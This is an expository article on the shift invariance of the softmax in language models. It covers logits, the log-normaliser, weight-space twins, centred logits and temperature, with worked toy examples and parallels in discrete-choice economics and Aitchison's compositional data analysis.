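# Shift invariance of the softmax and why language-model logits are not identifiable

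## How a language model turns scores into next-token probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To write text, a chatbot picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The model first computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate token. A fixed formula, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, often work with the logits instead of the probabilities, so their conclusions depend on what information the logits contain.

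### From text to a vector

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, but recent models exceed that. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) lists 128,256 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 151,936 for two Qwen3 models. The Kimi team at Moonshot lists about 160,000 for its 2026 model K3.

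A language model predicts one token at a time from the tokens before it, which are called its context. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

For a running example, take the context "The plane landed in" and pretend that the vocabulary has four tokens: Paris, London, Rome and "the".

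Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that represent each token in the context as a long list of numbers, a vector. The model starts by looking up a stored vector for the token, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers of two types. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text, while MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately. Neither type overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. At the end of a model with L attention layers and L MLP layers, the residual stream at the last position is

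x = e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the embedding of the last token, a_l is the output of the l-th attention layer and m_l that of the l-th MLP layer. An attention layer's output is itself a sum, with one term for each of its attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside it. So x splits exactly into the contributions of a few hundred or a few thousand components.

Some of the newest models no longer simply add up their layers' outputs. Kimi built K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on a design called Attention Residuals, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses it. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, in which the input to each layer is a weighted sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. The weights are positive, add up to one and vary from token to token. The AliceAI model uses a block version that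 needs fewer computing resources. This version adds the outputs within each block of eight layers in the ordinary way and applies the weights to the block totals. Each component's output is therefore multiplied by a factor that depends on the context, which makes its contribution harder to calculate. The model still converts scores into probabilities in the same way.

### The final normalisation

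Before the model computes any scores, it rescales x. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts from each coordinate of x the mean of all the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that networks could do without the subtraction. Their RMSNorm divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies by the learned weights, with no subtraction and no offset:

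RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of coordinates, γ holds the learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Implementations add a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. With all weights at 1 and no offset, the vector (3, 1, −1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) under LayerNorm and (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) under RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich found that networks with RMSNorm performed about as well as those with LayerNorm and took 7% to 64% less time to run, depending on the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that all modern language models use RMSNorm, naming Llama, Mistral and Qwen. LayerNorm is still common in interpretability research, partly because the Pythia models, which are popular with researchers, use it.

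LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates of x. This is not the mean score over the vocabulary, because the model has not computed those scores yet. The division affects how confident the model's predictions are, which the later discussion of temperature covers. The output of the normalisation is the final hidden state, h.

### From the vector to the logits

The unembedding matrix W holds one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row for token i, written w_i, is that token's output embedding, and it has as many coordinates as h. The logit of token i is the dot product of the two:

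z_i = w_i · h

Some models add an output bias, a learned constant for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 coordinates and W contains about 525 million numbers.

In a toy version with two coordinates, h = (1, 2) and the output embeddings are (1, 1) for Paris, (0, 1) for London, (1, 0) for Rome and (2, −1) for "the". The dot products of h with these embeddings are the logits of the running example, z = (3, 2, 1, 0).

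Since a dot product distributes over a sum, each logit splits up as the residual stream does. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum of terms from each attention head, each MLP layer and the embedding. Their equation omits the final normalisation, as does most of the analysis by Elhage and colleagues. To include it, one has to treat the divisor, RMS(x) or the standard deviation, as fixed for the given context, as Xu does explicitly. This assumption is harmless for dividing up the logits of a single run, but only approximate for predicting what would happen if a component's output changed, because the divisor would change too.

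### The softmax and the log-normaliser

Logits can be any real numbers. Probabilities have to be positive and add up to one. In 1989 the speech researcher John Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, faced this mismatch in networks that sort patterns into classes. The usual remedy at the time was to squash each output separately into the range between 0 and 1, which keeps the outputs positive but does nothing to make them add up to one. Bridle proposed exponentiating every score and dividing by the total:

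p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Both steps preserve the order of the scores, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Bridle called the function softmax because it is a smooth version of the rule that assigns all the probability to the largest score. As Aboulalaâ points out, it is convenient because the network can output any vector without having to enforce positivity and a sum of one at every step. Attention layers and the Attention Residuals design also contain softmaxes, but from here on the word means the one over the vocabulary.

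Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the form that matters most for what follows:

log p_i = z_i − LSE(z), where LSE(z) = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The log-normaliser LSE(z), short for "log-sum-exp", is a single number for the whole context. Subtracting it from each logit gives that token's log-probability. All logarithms here are natural.

In the running example, the four exponentials are 20.086, 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Their sum is 31.193, and the logarithm of that sum is 3.440.

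| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 20.086 | 0.644 | −0.440 |
| London | 2 | 7.389 | 0.237 | −1.440 |
| Rome | 1 | 2.718 | 0.087 | −2.440 |
| the | 0 | 1.000 | 0.032 | −3.440 |

The log-normaliser is always greater than the largest logit. The gap between them equals the top token's negative log-probability, which is 0.440 here. It shrinks towards zero as that token's probability approaches 1. It is largest when all the logits are equal, when it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 1.386 for four tokens and about 11.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

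The size of a change in the logits is a poor guide to its effect on the probabilities. Lowering the logit of "the" from 0 to −5 only raises the probability of Paris from 0.644 to 0.665. Raising the logit of London from 2 to 3, a change a fifth of the size, brings London level with Paris at 0.458 each. Xu found the same mismatch in ten real models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The experiment altered the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, and compared the result with random alterations of the same length. The logits moved less than under the random alterations, yet the predicted distribution changed several times as much on average. The effect varied considerably, and the total change in the prediction exceeded the random one in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. Where the effect is large, it is probably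 because these directions carry much of the difference between the model's leading candidates, which hold most of the probability.

### Two meanings of "logit"

Statisticians had the word first. Joseph Berkson coined it in 1944, as an abbreviation of "logistic unit", for the function

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that an event happens. In this sense a logit is computed from a probability. In machine learning the word has come to mean any score that goes into a softmax. The documentation of PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, part of a widely used programming library, specifies "unnormalized logits" as the input and notes that they need not be positive or sum to one.

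With two outcomes the meanings can coincide. If one outcome has the score z and the other has a score fixed at 0, the softmax gives the first a probability of exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1), and the log-odds of that probability are exactly z. With a larger vocabulary they come apart. The log-odds of token i against everything else are

log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = z_i − log Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j)

The machine-learning logit for Paris is 3. The other three exponentials add up to 11.107, whose logarithm is 2.408, so the statistician's logit is 3 − 2.408 = 0.592. We can work out the statistician's logit from Paris's probability of 0.644 alone. From here on, "logit" means the machine-learning logit.

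### What the training loss depends on

A model gets its weights by training on text, and the quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. At each position the loss is the log-probability of the token that actually came next, with the sign reversed. If that token is y,

loss = −log p_y = LSE(z) − z_y

and training minimises the average over all positions. In the running example the loss is 0.440 if the next token turns out to be Paris, 2.440 if it is Rome and 3.440 if it is "the".

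Bridle justified this score by supposing that the network chose its answers at random, each with the probability it had assigned. The chance of getting every training example right would then be the product of the probabilities assigned to the correct answers, and maximising that product is the same as minimising the sum of the losses. For text, the product is the probability that the model gives to the training corpus, so minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood estimation. Aboulalaâ notes another reason to prefer the logarithm to other penalties. Apart from rescaling and adding a constant, it is the only penalty that depends only on the probability of the observed token and has its lowest expected value when the model's probabilities are the true ones.

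The logits of the wrong tokens affect the loss only through the log-normaliser. If Paris is correct and we exchange the logits of London and Rome, so that z = (3, 1, 2, 0), the two cities swap probabilities, but the log-normaliser stays at 3.440 and the loss stays at 0.440. If we instead give all three wrong tokens the logit 1.309, the model's predictions about London, Rome and "the" change considerably, but the exponentials of the wrong tokens still add up to 11.107 and the loss is again 0.440. At a given position, two sets of logits that give the correct token the same log-probability have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. The model learns to distinguish London from Rome from other contexts, where other tokens are correct.

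Sometimes the training target is a whole distribution over tokens, for example when one model learns to imitate another. PyTorch then computes the loss as the negative average of all the tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by the target distribution. The loss still depends on the logits only through the log-probabilities.

The loss for Paris depends on the difference 3 − 3.440 = −0.440. The probability of Paris is the exponential of that difference, about 64%. This leaves open whether the score of 3 means anything on its own.

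## Why a constant added to every logit changes nothing

We can't learn anything about the probability of Paris from its logit of 3 alone. If we add the same number to the logits of Paris, London, Rome and "the", all four probabilities stay the same. This property of the softmax is called shift invariance. Adding a constant to every logit is also the only change that leaves all the probabilities the same, so we can recover the logits from the probabilities except for an unknown constant added to all of them.

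### The proof and its converse

Let c be any number, and write 1 for the vector whose entries are all 1, so that z + c1 is the logit vector with c added to every entry. The softmax gives token i the probability

softmax(z + c1)_i = exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c)

= exp(c) exp(z_i) / (exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j))

= exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

= softmax(z)_i

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(c), because exp(z_i + c) = exp(c) exp(z_i). This factor is the same for every token, so it can be taken outside the sum in the denominator, and since it is never zero, it cancels with the exp(c) in the numerator. The log-probabilities are also unchanged. The log-normaliser increases by c, since LSE(z + c1) = LSE(z) + c, so each log-probability is (z_i + c) − (LSE(z) + c) = z_i − LSE(z).

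For the converse, suppose that two logit vectors z and z′ give the same probabilities p. Every probability is positive, so we can divide one by another and take the logarithm. The two denominators are equal and cancel, which leaves

log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j = z′_i − z′_j

Rearranging gives z′_i − z_i = z′_j − z_j. Since i and j can be any tokens, this difference is the same for every token. If we call it c, then z′ = z + c1.

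This argument requires every probability to be positive, which the softmax guarantees when the logits are finite. Software usually forbids a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, and the result then applies to the remaining tokens.

Subtracting 100 from every logit in the running example gives (−97, −98, −99, −100). The exponential for Paris becomes about 7.47 × 10⁻⁴³ and the sum of the four exponentials becomes about 1.160 × 10⁻⁴², but their ratio is still 0.644. The log-normaliser also falls by 100, from 3.440 to −96.560, so the log-probability of Paris is still −97 − (−96.560) = −0.440.

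On a computer, overflow and rounding can break the invariance. If we had added 100 instead, the exponential for Paris would have exceeded the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Programmers avoid this by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before they exponentiate, which shift invariance allows because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A large constant can also erase small differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. The logits 3.1 and 3.2 are distinct in this format, but if we add 100 to each, both results round to 103.

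### One free constant for every context

A language model computes a new logit vector for every context, and each vector has its own free constant. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved both directions of the result for all contexts at once. They put the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities into a matrix A, with one row per context and one column per token. Their Property 1 states that a matrix of logits A′ gives the true probabilities if and only if

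A′ = A + ΛJ

where J is a matrix of ones and Λ is a diagonal matrix. The diagonal of Λ holds one arbitrary number for each context. In Llama-3.1-8B, with its 128,256 tokens, the predictions in each context therefore fix 128,255 numbers and leave one free. That is a tiny share of the total, but the free number is part of every raw logit.

Yang and colleagues asked whether a model with short hidden states can predict language correctly. If h has d coordinates, the model's matrix of logits has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent. To predict correctly, the model can produce any matrix in the family A + ΛJ, so it can use whichever constants make its task easiest. But changing the constants only adds a multiple of the all-ones row to each row, so the ranks of any two members differ by at most 1, and the best choice of constants lowers the required d by at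 most 1. If d < rank(A) − 1, the model must get some context wrong, however powerful the rest of the network is. This limit is the "softmax bottleneck" in the paper's title.

In the toy model from the previous section, the hidden state has two coordinates, so the raw logits have rank 2 however many contexts we collect. The log-probabilities have rank 3, because subtracting the log-normaliser shifts all four logits equally, by an amount that varies between contexts, and no hidden state in this model can produce that shift.

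A trained model computes definite raw logits in every context. Their overall level is undetermined only in the sense that the predictions neither depend on it nor reveal it. Physicists call a quantity whose value has no observable effect a gauge, and some machine-learning researchers have borrowed the word. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, state that any distribution without zeros has a unique set of "gauge-fixed" logits, meaning logits whose additive constant is set by a rule. Their softmax runs over whole chains of reasoning instead of single tokens, but the algebra is the same.

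### The same freedom in the weights

The free constant also has a counterpart in the model's weights. Take any vector a with as many coordinates as h, and subtract it from every row of the unembedding matrix W. The new logit of token i is

(w_i − a) · h = z_i − a · h

The last term does not depend on i, so it shifts every logit in a context by the same amount. The edited model therefore makes the same predictions as the original in every context.

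Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a version of this as the first lemma in a study of when a trained classifier recovers the variables that generated its data. They remark that only the differences between the rows of W matter, and they centre W by subtracting the mean output embedding μ from every row before they measure anything about it. Without centring, the rank of W can overstate the number of directions in h that affect the prediction. For example, with just two tokens, whose output embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), W has rank 2, but the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two coordinates of h, which is a single direction. Centring turns the rows into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which reduces the rank to 1.

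In the toy model, subtracting μ = (1, 0.25) from each output embedding gives (0, 0.75) for Paris, (−1, 0.75) for London, (0, −0.25) for Rome and (1, −1.25) for "the". With h = (1, 2), the logits become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. They now add up to zero, and the gaps between them are unchanged.

If we subtract a = (100, 0) instead, we get the earlier example, because a · h = 100. In another context with h = (−1, 1), the same edit raises every logit by 100. One edit to the weights can therefore raise the logits in one context and lower them in another. Such edits cannot produce every pattern of constants, because the shift has to be a linear function of h. In Llama-3.1-8B, a has only 4,096 coordinates, whereas Λ allows a separate number for every possible context.

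Some models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the unembedding. Anyone who edits W in such a model has to store the result as a separate copy, because otherwise the edit would also change the input embeddings, and therefore h and the predictions.

The original model and its edited copy have the same layers, hidden states and predictions, so comparing them can test claims about logits. If a claim is true of one model and false of the other, it is not a claim about their predictions.

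### Which quantities the predictions determine

A quantity is determined by the predictions if it keeps its value when we add a separate arbitrary constant to the logits of each context. A weighted sum of logits meets this condition exactly when its weights add up to zero within every context. The difference between two logits in the same context has weights 1 and −1, so it is determined. So is a centred logit, which is a logit minus the mean logit over the vocabulary. With four tokens, it has weight 0.75 on its own token and −0.25 on each of the others. A single raw logit has weight 1, so it is not determined. The difference between Paris's raw logits in two contexts is not determined either, because its weights of 1 and −1 are in different contexts and don't add up to zero within either one.

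In the table, c is the constant added in one context and c′ the constant added in another.

| Quantity | Effect of adding the constants | Determined by the predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference between two tokens in one context | None | Yes |
| Change in a logit difference from one context to another | None | Yes |
| Log-probability, in one context or compared across contexts | None | Yes |
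| Centred logit | None | Yes |
| Ranking of the tokens, and the training loss | None | Yes |
| Raw logit of one token | Moves by c | No |
| Mean logit, and the log-normaliser | Move by c | No |
| Raw logit of a token compared across prompts or models | Moves by c − c′ | No |
| Change in a raw logit when someone intervenes on the model | Moves by the difference between the constants before and after | No |

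The last row is correct even though an intervention compares two runs of the same model. The constant cancels between the runs only if the intervention leaves it unchanged, and we cannot determine from the predictions whether it did.

Suppose a researcher replaces the toy model's hidden state (1, 2) with (3, 1). The logits go from (3, 2, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 3, 5), so the logit of Paris rises by 1. In the twin made by subtracting a = (1, 0) from every row of W, the same intervention changes the logits from (2, 1, 0, −1) to (1, −2, 0, 2), so the logit of Paris falls by 1. The two models give the same probabilities before and after the intervention, and in both the probability of Paris drops from 0.644 to 0.242. Whether the intervention raises or lowers the logit of Paris therefore depends on which twin the researcher has.

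To relate the change in a logit to the change in the prediction, write log p_i = z_i − LSE(z) for each run and subtract the first from the second:

Δlog p_i = Δz_i − ΔLSE(z)

In the original model, the logit of Paris rises by 1 and the log-normaliser rises by 1.980. In the twin, the logit falls by 1 and the log-normaliser falls by 0.020. The log-probability falls by 0.980 in both. A raw change in a logit can mean little. Rome's logit rises by 2 in the original and stays at 0 in the twin, but its probability only rises from 0.087 to 0.089 in both models.

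People often sum up shift invariance by saying that only differences between logits matter. That is true if it means that the probabilities depend on the logits only through their differences, but it can suggest that a number is meaningful only when it compares one token with another. The log-probability −0.440 does not compare Paris with any particular token. It means a probability of 64.4%, and it would mean the same in any other context or model. It has this absolute meaning because the requirement that the probabilities add up to one has already fixed its constant. We can write it in terms of differences alone:

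log p_i = −log Σ_j exp(z_j − z_i)

For Paris this is −log(1 + 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.050) = −0.440. The sum includes every token in the vocabulary, so a single logit difference is not enough to compute it. If we raise only the logit of "the" from 0 to 5, the difference between the Paris and London logits stays at 1, but the probability of Paris falls from 0.644 to 0.112 and that of London from 0.237 to 0.041.

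### Three ways to fix the constant

Anyone who wants to report a score for a single token has to pick a rule that fixes the constant. The common rules subtract something that itself moves with the constant, so that the result does not. Log-probabilities subtract the log-normaliser, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Centred logits subtract the mean logit, which makes the scores average zero. The third rule picks a reference token and subtracts its logit, so that this token scores zero. Here are all three for the running example, with Paris as the reference:

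| Token | Raw logit | Raw logit minus 100 | Log-probability | Centred logit | Relative to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | −97 | −0.440 | 1.5 | 0 |
| London | 2 | −98 | −1.440 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Rome | 1 | −99 | −2.440 | −0.5 | −2 |
| the | 0 | −100 | −3.440 | −1.5 | −3 |

Every column falls by 1 from each row to the next. The last three columns are the same whichever column of raw logits we start from. With "the" as the reference, the scores would be 3, 2, 1 and 0, which match the original logits only because the toy model gave "the" a logit of 0.

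Log-probabilities are the easiest to interpret, because exponentiating one gives the probability and we can compare them across contexts. But computing them requires subtracting the log-normaliser, which is not a weighted sum of logits and so does not split into contributions from the model's components as a logit does. The other two conventions subtract the mean logit or the reference token's logit, both of which split this way, so the shifted logits do too. Direct logit attribution, which has its own section, uses this split.

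A centred logit is a token's logit minus the mean logit of the vocabulary, so it requires no reference token. The mean counts every token equally, however improbable. In the previous section, lowering the logit of "the" from 0 to −5 barely changed the probability of Paris, but it cut the mean logit from 1.5 to 0.25 and so raised the centred logit of Paris from 1.5 to 2.75. In a real vocabulary, a single token has little effect on the mean, but tens of thousands of improbable tokens can change it a lot if their logits move together.

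Centred logits can be computed from a model's probabilities alone, so they do not require a neural network. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens and define its logits as the log-probabilities minus their mean over the vocabulary. They arrange these logits in a table with one row for each opening stretch of text and one column for each pair of continuation and next token. For OLMo2-1B, with 4,000 openings and 4,000 continuations, they found that a low-rank matrix approximates the table, with an error that shrinks slowly as the rank grows. Centring is essential here because each row covers thousands of contexts, one for each continuation, and each context has its own free constant. Leaving arbitrary constants in could give the table a far higher rank,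 even though they have no effect on the model's predictions. In the table of Yang and colleagues, each row is a single context, so the constants could change the rank by only 1.

Scores relative to a reference token are log-odds. With Paris as the reference, Rome's score of −2 means that Paris is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as Rome. Such scores suit comparisons, such as whether the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. But the choice of reference affects how a change looks. If "the" is the reference and its logit falls by 5, the scores of all three cities rise by 5, although the differences between them stay the same. If Paris is the reference, only the score of "the" changes, from −3 to −8.

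### What an outside observer can recover

Companies often keep a model's weights secret and let users query it through an interface that returns log-probabilities at most. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, point out that centring a full set of log-probabilities gives exactly the centred logits. The log-normaliser enters each log-probability and their mean alike, so it cancels:

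log p_i − mean(log p) = (z_i − LSE(z)) − (mean(z) − LSE(z)) = z_i − mean(z)

In the running example, the mean log-probability is −1.940. Subtracting it from the log-probability of Paris gives −0.440 + 1.940 = 1.5, the centred logit in the table above. The observer also learns that the log-normaliser is 1.940 above the mean logit, but can't determine that their values are 3.440 and 1.5, because subtracting 100 from every logit would change them to −96.560 and −98.5 and leave every probability the same.

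To compute the mean, the observer needs the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. An interface that lists only the few most probable tokens gives the logit differences among those tokens but not their centred logits. Finlayson and colleagues note that users of OpenAI's interface could obtain the missing tokens' log-probabilities through a setting that adds a chosen bias to a token's logit. Shift invariance explains why this works. If a bias b lifts token i into the list next to token j, the difference between their listed log-probabilities is z_i − z_j + b, and the user can subtract b to recover z_i − z_j. The bias also changes the log-normaliser, but this shifts both log-probabilities equally and cancels in the difference. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave any access to log-probabilities, and it did so for only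 a handful of models. A provider may also divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax, and the observer then recovers the centred logits divided by that temperature.

The centred logits can still identify the model that produced them. Before its learned weights are applied, the final normalisation gives the hidden state a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The learned weights and the unembedding matrix then stretch and rotate this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape is specific to the model. Centring is linear, so the centred logits also lie on an ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues took outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss and measured the distance from each output to every model's ellipse. The ellipse of the model that produced the output was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the finished Olmo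 2 from the last version saved before it.

That test requires knowledge of the final layers. Finlayson and colleagues worked out the ellipse of a small model, with a million parameters, from its outputs alone. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they estimated that the queries would cost more than $16 million at the prices of the time and that fitting the ellipse with their algorithm would take thousands of years. Even an attacker with unlimited resources would not get the free constant, because everything the method recovers comes from the centred unembedding matrix, and twins that differ only in their mean output embedding have the same ellipse.

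### Older versions of the idea

Economists' models of how people choose between options, such as ways of getting to work, have the same shift invariance. These models give each option a utility and assume that a person takes the option with the highest. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, SAS's documentation for a program that fits such models, notes that adding a constant to every option's utility leaves the choice the same, so only differences in utility matter. Analysts cannot observe utilities completely, so they add random noise to them. If the noise is independent for each option and follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly a softmax of the utilities without the noise. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) calls this model's shift invariance translation redundancy. It also lists a redundancy of scale, which relates to temperature,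 the subject of the next section.

Economists usually remove the redundancy before they estimate anything, because otherwise many sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well. The manual for the statistics package Stata explains how to do this in a model developed by the economist Daniel McFadden. Utility depends partly on features of the option, such as its price, and partly on features of the person, such as income. If a higher income raised the utility of every option equally, it would not affect the choices. The model therefore has a separate income coefficient for every option except one, and likewise a separate intercept, which is the option's baseline utility. With four ways of getting to work, two features of the options (price and travel time) and one feature of the person (income), the analyst estimates 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 coefficients instead of 10. This is the reference-token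 convention, with one option serving as the token whose score is zero. Developers of language models usually leave the redundancy in place, so the constant takes whatever value results from training.

Economists also noticed that the ratio between two softmax probabilities depends only on the two options' utilities, a property they call independence from irrelevant alternatives. If we remove Rome from the example and rescale the rest, Paris rises from 0.644 to 0.705 and London from 0.237 to 0.259, and Paris remains e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. This property is not always realistic. Betancourt describes commuters who choose between a car and a blue bus. If half of them drive and the city adds an identical red bus, the model predicts that only a third will drive, although nothing has changed for the drivers. The prediction is wrong because the model holds the utilities fixed when a new option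 appears. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and recomputes every logit for each context, so the property does not restrict it in this way.

In statistics, the idea goes back to John Aitchison's work on compositions, data that record the proportions of a whole, such as the minerals in a rock. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (2022) traces the idea to a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society on 13 January 1982. In *The Statistical Analysis of Compositional Data*, Aitchison later built a methodology on the observation that only the relative sizes of the parts matter. The amounts (30, 50, 20) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) describe the same composition, since one is a hundred times the other. Taking logarithms turns this common factor into a constant added to each logarithm. The exponentials of the logits are like the amounts, and the softmax rescales them to proportions.

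The methods correspond closely too. Aitchison's 2003 lecture *Compositional Data Analysis* describes two main ways to transform a composition. The centred log-ratio divides each part by the geometric mean of all the parts and takes the logarithm. Applied to next-token probabilities, it gives the centred logits. The additive log-ratio divides by one chosen part instead, which gives the scores relative to a reference token. Aitchison spent years defending these methods against geologists who preferred to analyse the proportions directly, a preference he called "transformation resistance syndrome". He objected that proportions must add up to one, so a rise in one part forces others down, and an ordinary correlation then suggests a relationship that may not exist. Next-token probabilities have the same problem. When only the logit of "the" went up, "London" and "Paris" both lost probability,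 though the ratio of their probabilities stayed the same.

Log-ratios are undefined when any part is zero, and real compositions often lack an ingredient. The 2022 reappraisal found that simple ratios between pairs of parts worked well in case studies from geochemistry and genomics, but it also recommends power transformations, which can handle zeros. The softmax never produces an exact zero from finite logits, so next-token probabilities suit Aitchison's approach better than many rock compositions do.

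Aitchison's lecture also contains an illustration of why the change in a raw logit is undetermined. His planter holds water, soil and seed in proportions of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 in the evening, and 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 the next morning. Rain could have raised the water from 18 kilos to 36, leaving the 12 kilos of soil and 6 of seed unchanged. Or wind could have blown away half the soil and half the seed, leaving 18 kilos of water, 6 of soil and 3 of seed. A combination of rain and wind would also fit. We can tell from the proportions only that water doubled relative to soil and seed. Similarly, we cannot tell from the probabilities in the intervention example whether the logit of Rome rose by 2 or stayed at 0 while the others changed.

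Aitchison adds that outside evidence, such as windows rattling in the night and an empty rain gauge in the morning, could have let him blame the wind. A researcher who has a model's weights can similarly read the raw logits, but their level has no effect on the model's predictions, whereas the weight of the soil affects how hard the planter is to lift. The researcher's reading is accurate for that model, but its twin, which makes the same predictions, would give a different reading.

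## Temperature, normalisation and soft-capping

The previous section assumed that the logits go straight into the softmax. In practice, some models first apply a nonlinear function to them, and the software that runs a model often divides them by a temperature, adds biases or removes unlikely tokens. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, state the condition under which a constant added to every logit still has no effect. If g stands for everything that happens to the logits before the softmax, the condition is

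softmax(g(z + c1)) = softmax(g(z)) for all z and c

By the converse proved earlier, this holds exactly when g(z + c1) equals g(z) with the same constant added to every entry. The condition does not restrict anything the model does before it computes its logits.

### Temperature

The temperature T is a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

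A constant c added before the division becomes c/T after it. This is the same for every token, so it cancels as before. Every logit difference is divided by T. The running example, with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, gives these probabilities:

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| London | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| Rome | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| the | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

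Changing the temperature T never changes the order of the tokens by probability. As T approaches zero, the probability of Paris approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, the probability of each of the four tokens approaches 0.25. Entropy, the probability-weighted average of −log p_i, is a common measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0.948 at T = 1 and 1.245 at T = 2, and it cannot exceed 1.386 with four tokens.

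Dividing by a fixed temperature is essentially the only shift-compatible operation that applies the same continuous function to each logit separately. If g applies such a function f, the condition requires f(a + c) − f(a) to be the same for every a, for each shift c. Equal steps in a then produce equal changes in f, so the graph of f is a straight line. If f keeps the tokens in order, its slope is 1/T for some temperature T > 0, and its intercept only adds the same constant to every logit. Dividing by a temperature calculated from the logits is also compatible if that temperature depends only on their differences, as their standard deviation does.

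### Scale is a different kind of freedom

Adding 2 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying every logit by 2 does. If we know the temperature T, we can recover every logit difference by multiplying the log-odds by T. If we don't, we can't distinguish the logits (3, 2, 1, 0) at T = 1 from (6, 4, 2, 0) at T = 2, because both give the same probabilities. The probabilities then determine only the ratios between logit differences. For instance, the gap between Paris and Rome is twice the gap between Paris and London in both cases.

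This is the redundancy of scale that Betancourt lists for economists' choice models. If the random noise in people's utilities has scale T, their choice probabilities are the softmax of the utilities divided by T, so doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every choice the same. An economist cannot observe the noise and has to fix its scale by convention, whereas a researcher who runs an open model can usually set T = 1.

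Temperature can also be applied to log-probabilities alone, but they have to be renormalised afterwards. Dividing the four log-probabilities in the running example by 2 gives −0.220, −0.720, −1.220 and −1.720, whose exponentials add up to 1.763 instead of 1. Subtracting log 1.763 = 0.567 from each gives the correct values, including −0.787 for Paris, a probability of 0.455. The correction is necessary because the log-normaliser of the divided logits is 2.287, not half of the original 3.440. Applying a softmax to the divided log-probabilities renormalises them automatically.

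Reported log-probabilities therefore depend on whether the software computes them before or after applying the temperature. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, computes them from the model's raw output, before any temperature or penalty. At T = 2 it would report −0.440 for Paris, even though the sampler chooses Paris with a log-probability of −0.787. The logprobs-mode setting can instead return log-probabilities computed after all the processing steps, and the log-odds of Paris against London would then be 0.5 instead of 1. The user guide lists the default as a change from the previous version, so numbers from older experiments may not be comparable. The same setting can also return the raw logits, which include the arbitrary constant.

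### The final normalisation as a temperature

With RMSNorm and no output bias, the logit of token i is

z_i = w_i · (γ ⊙ x) / RMS(x)

The denominator is one number for the whole context and divides every logit. It therefore acts like a temperature that varies with the context.

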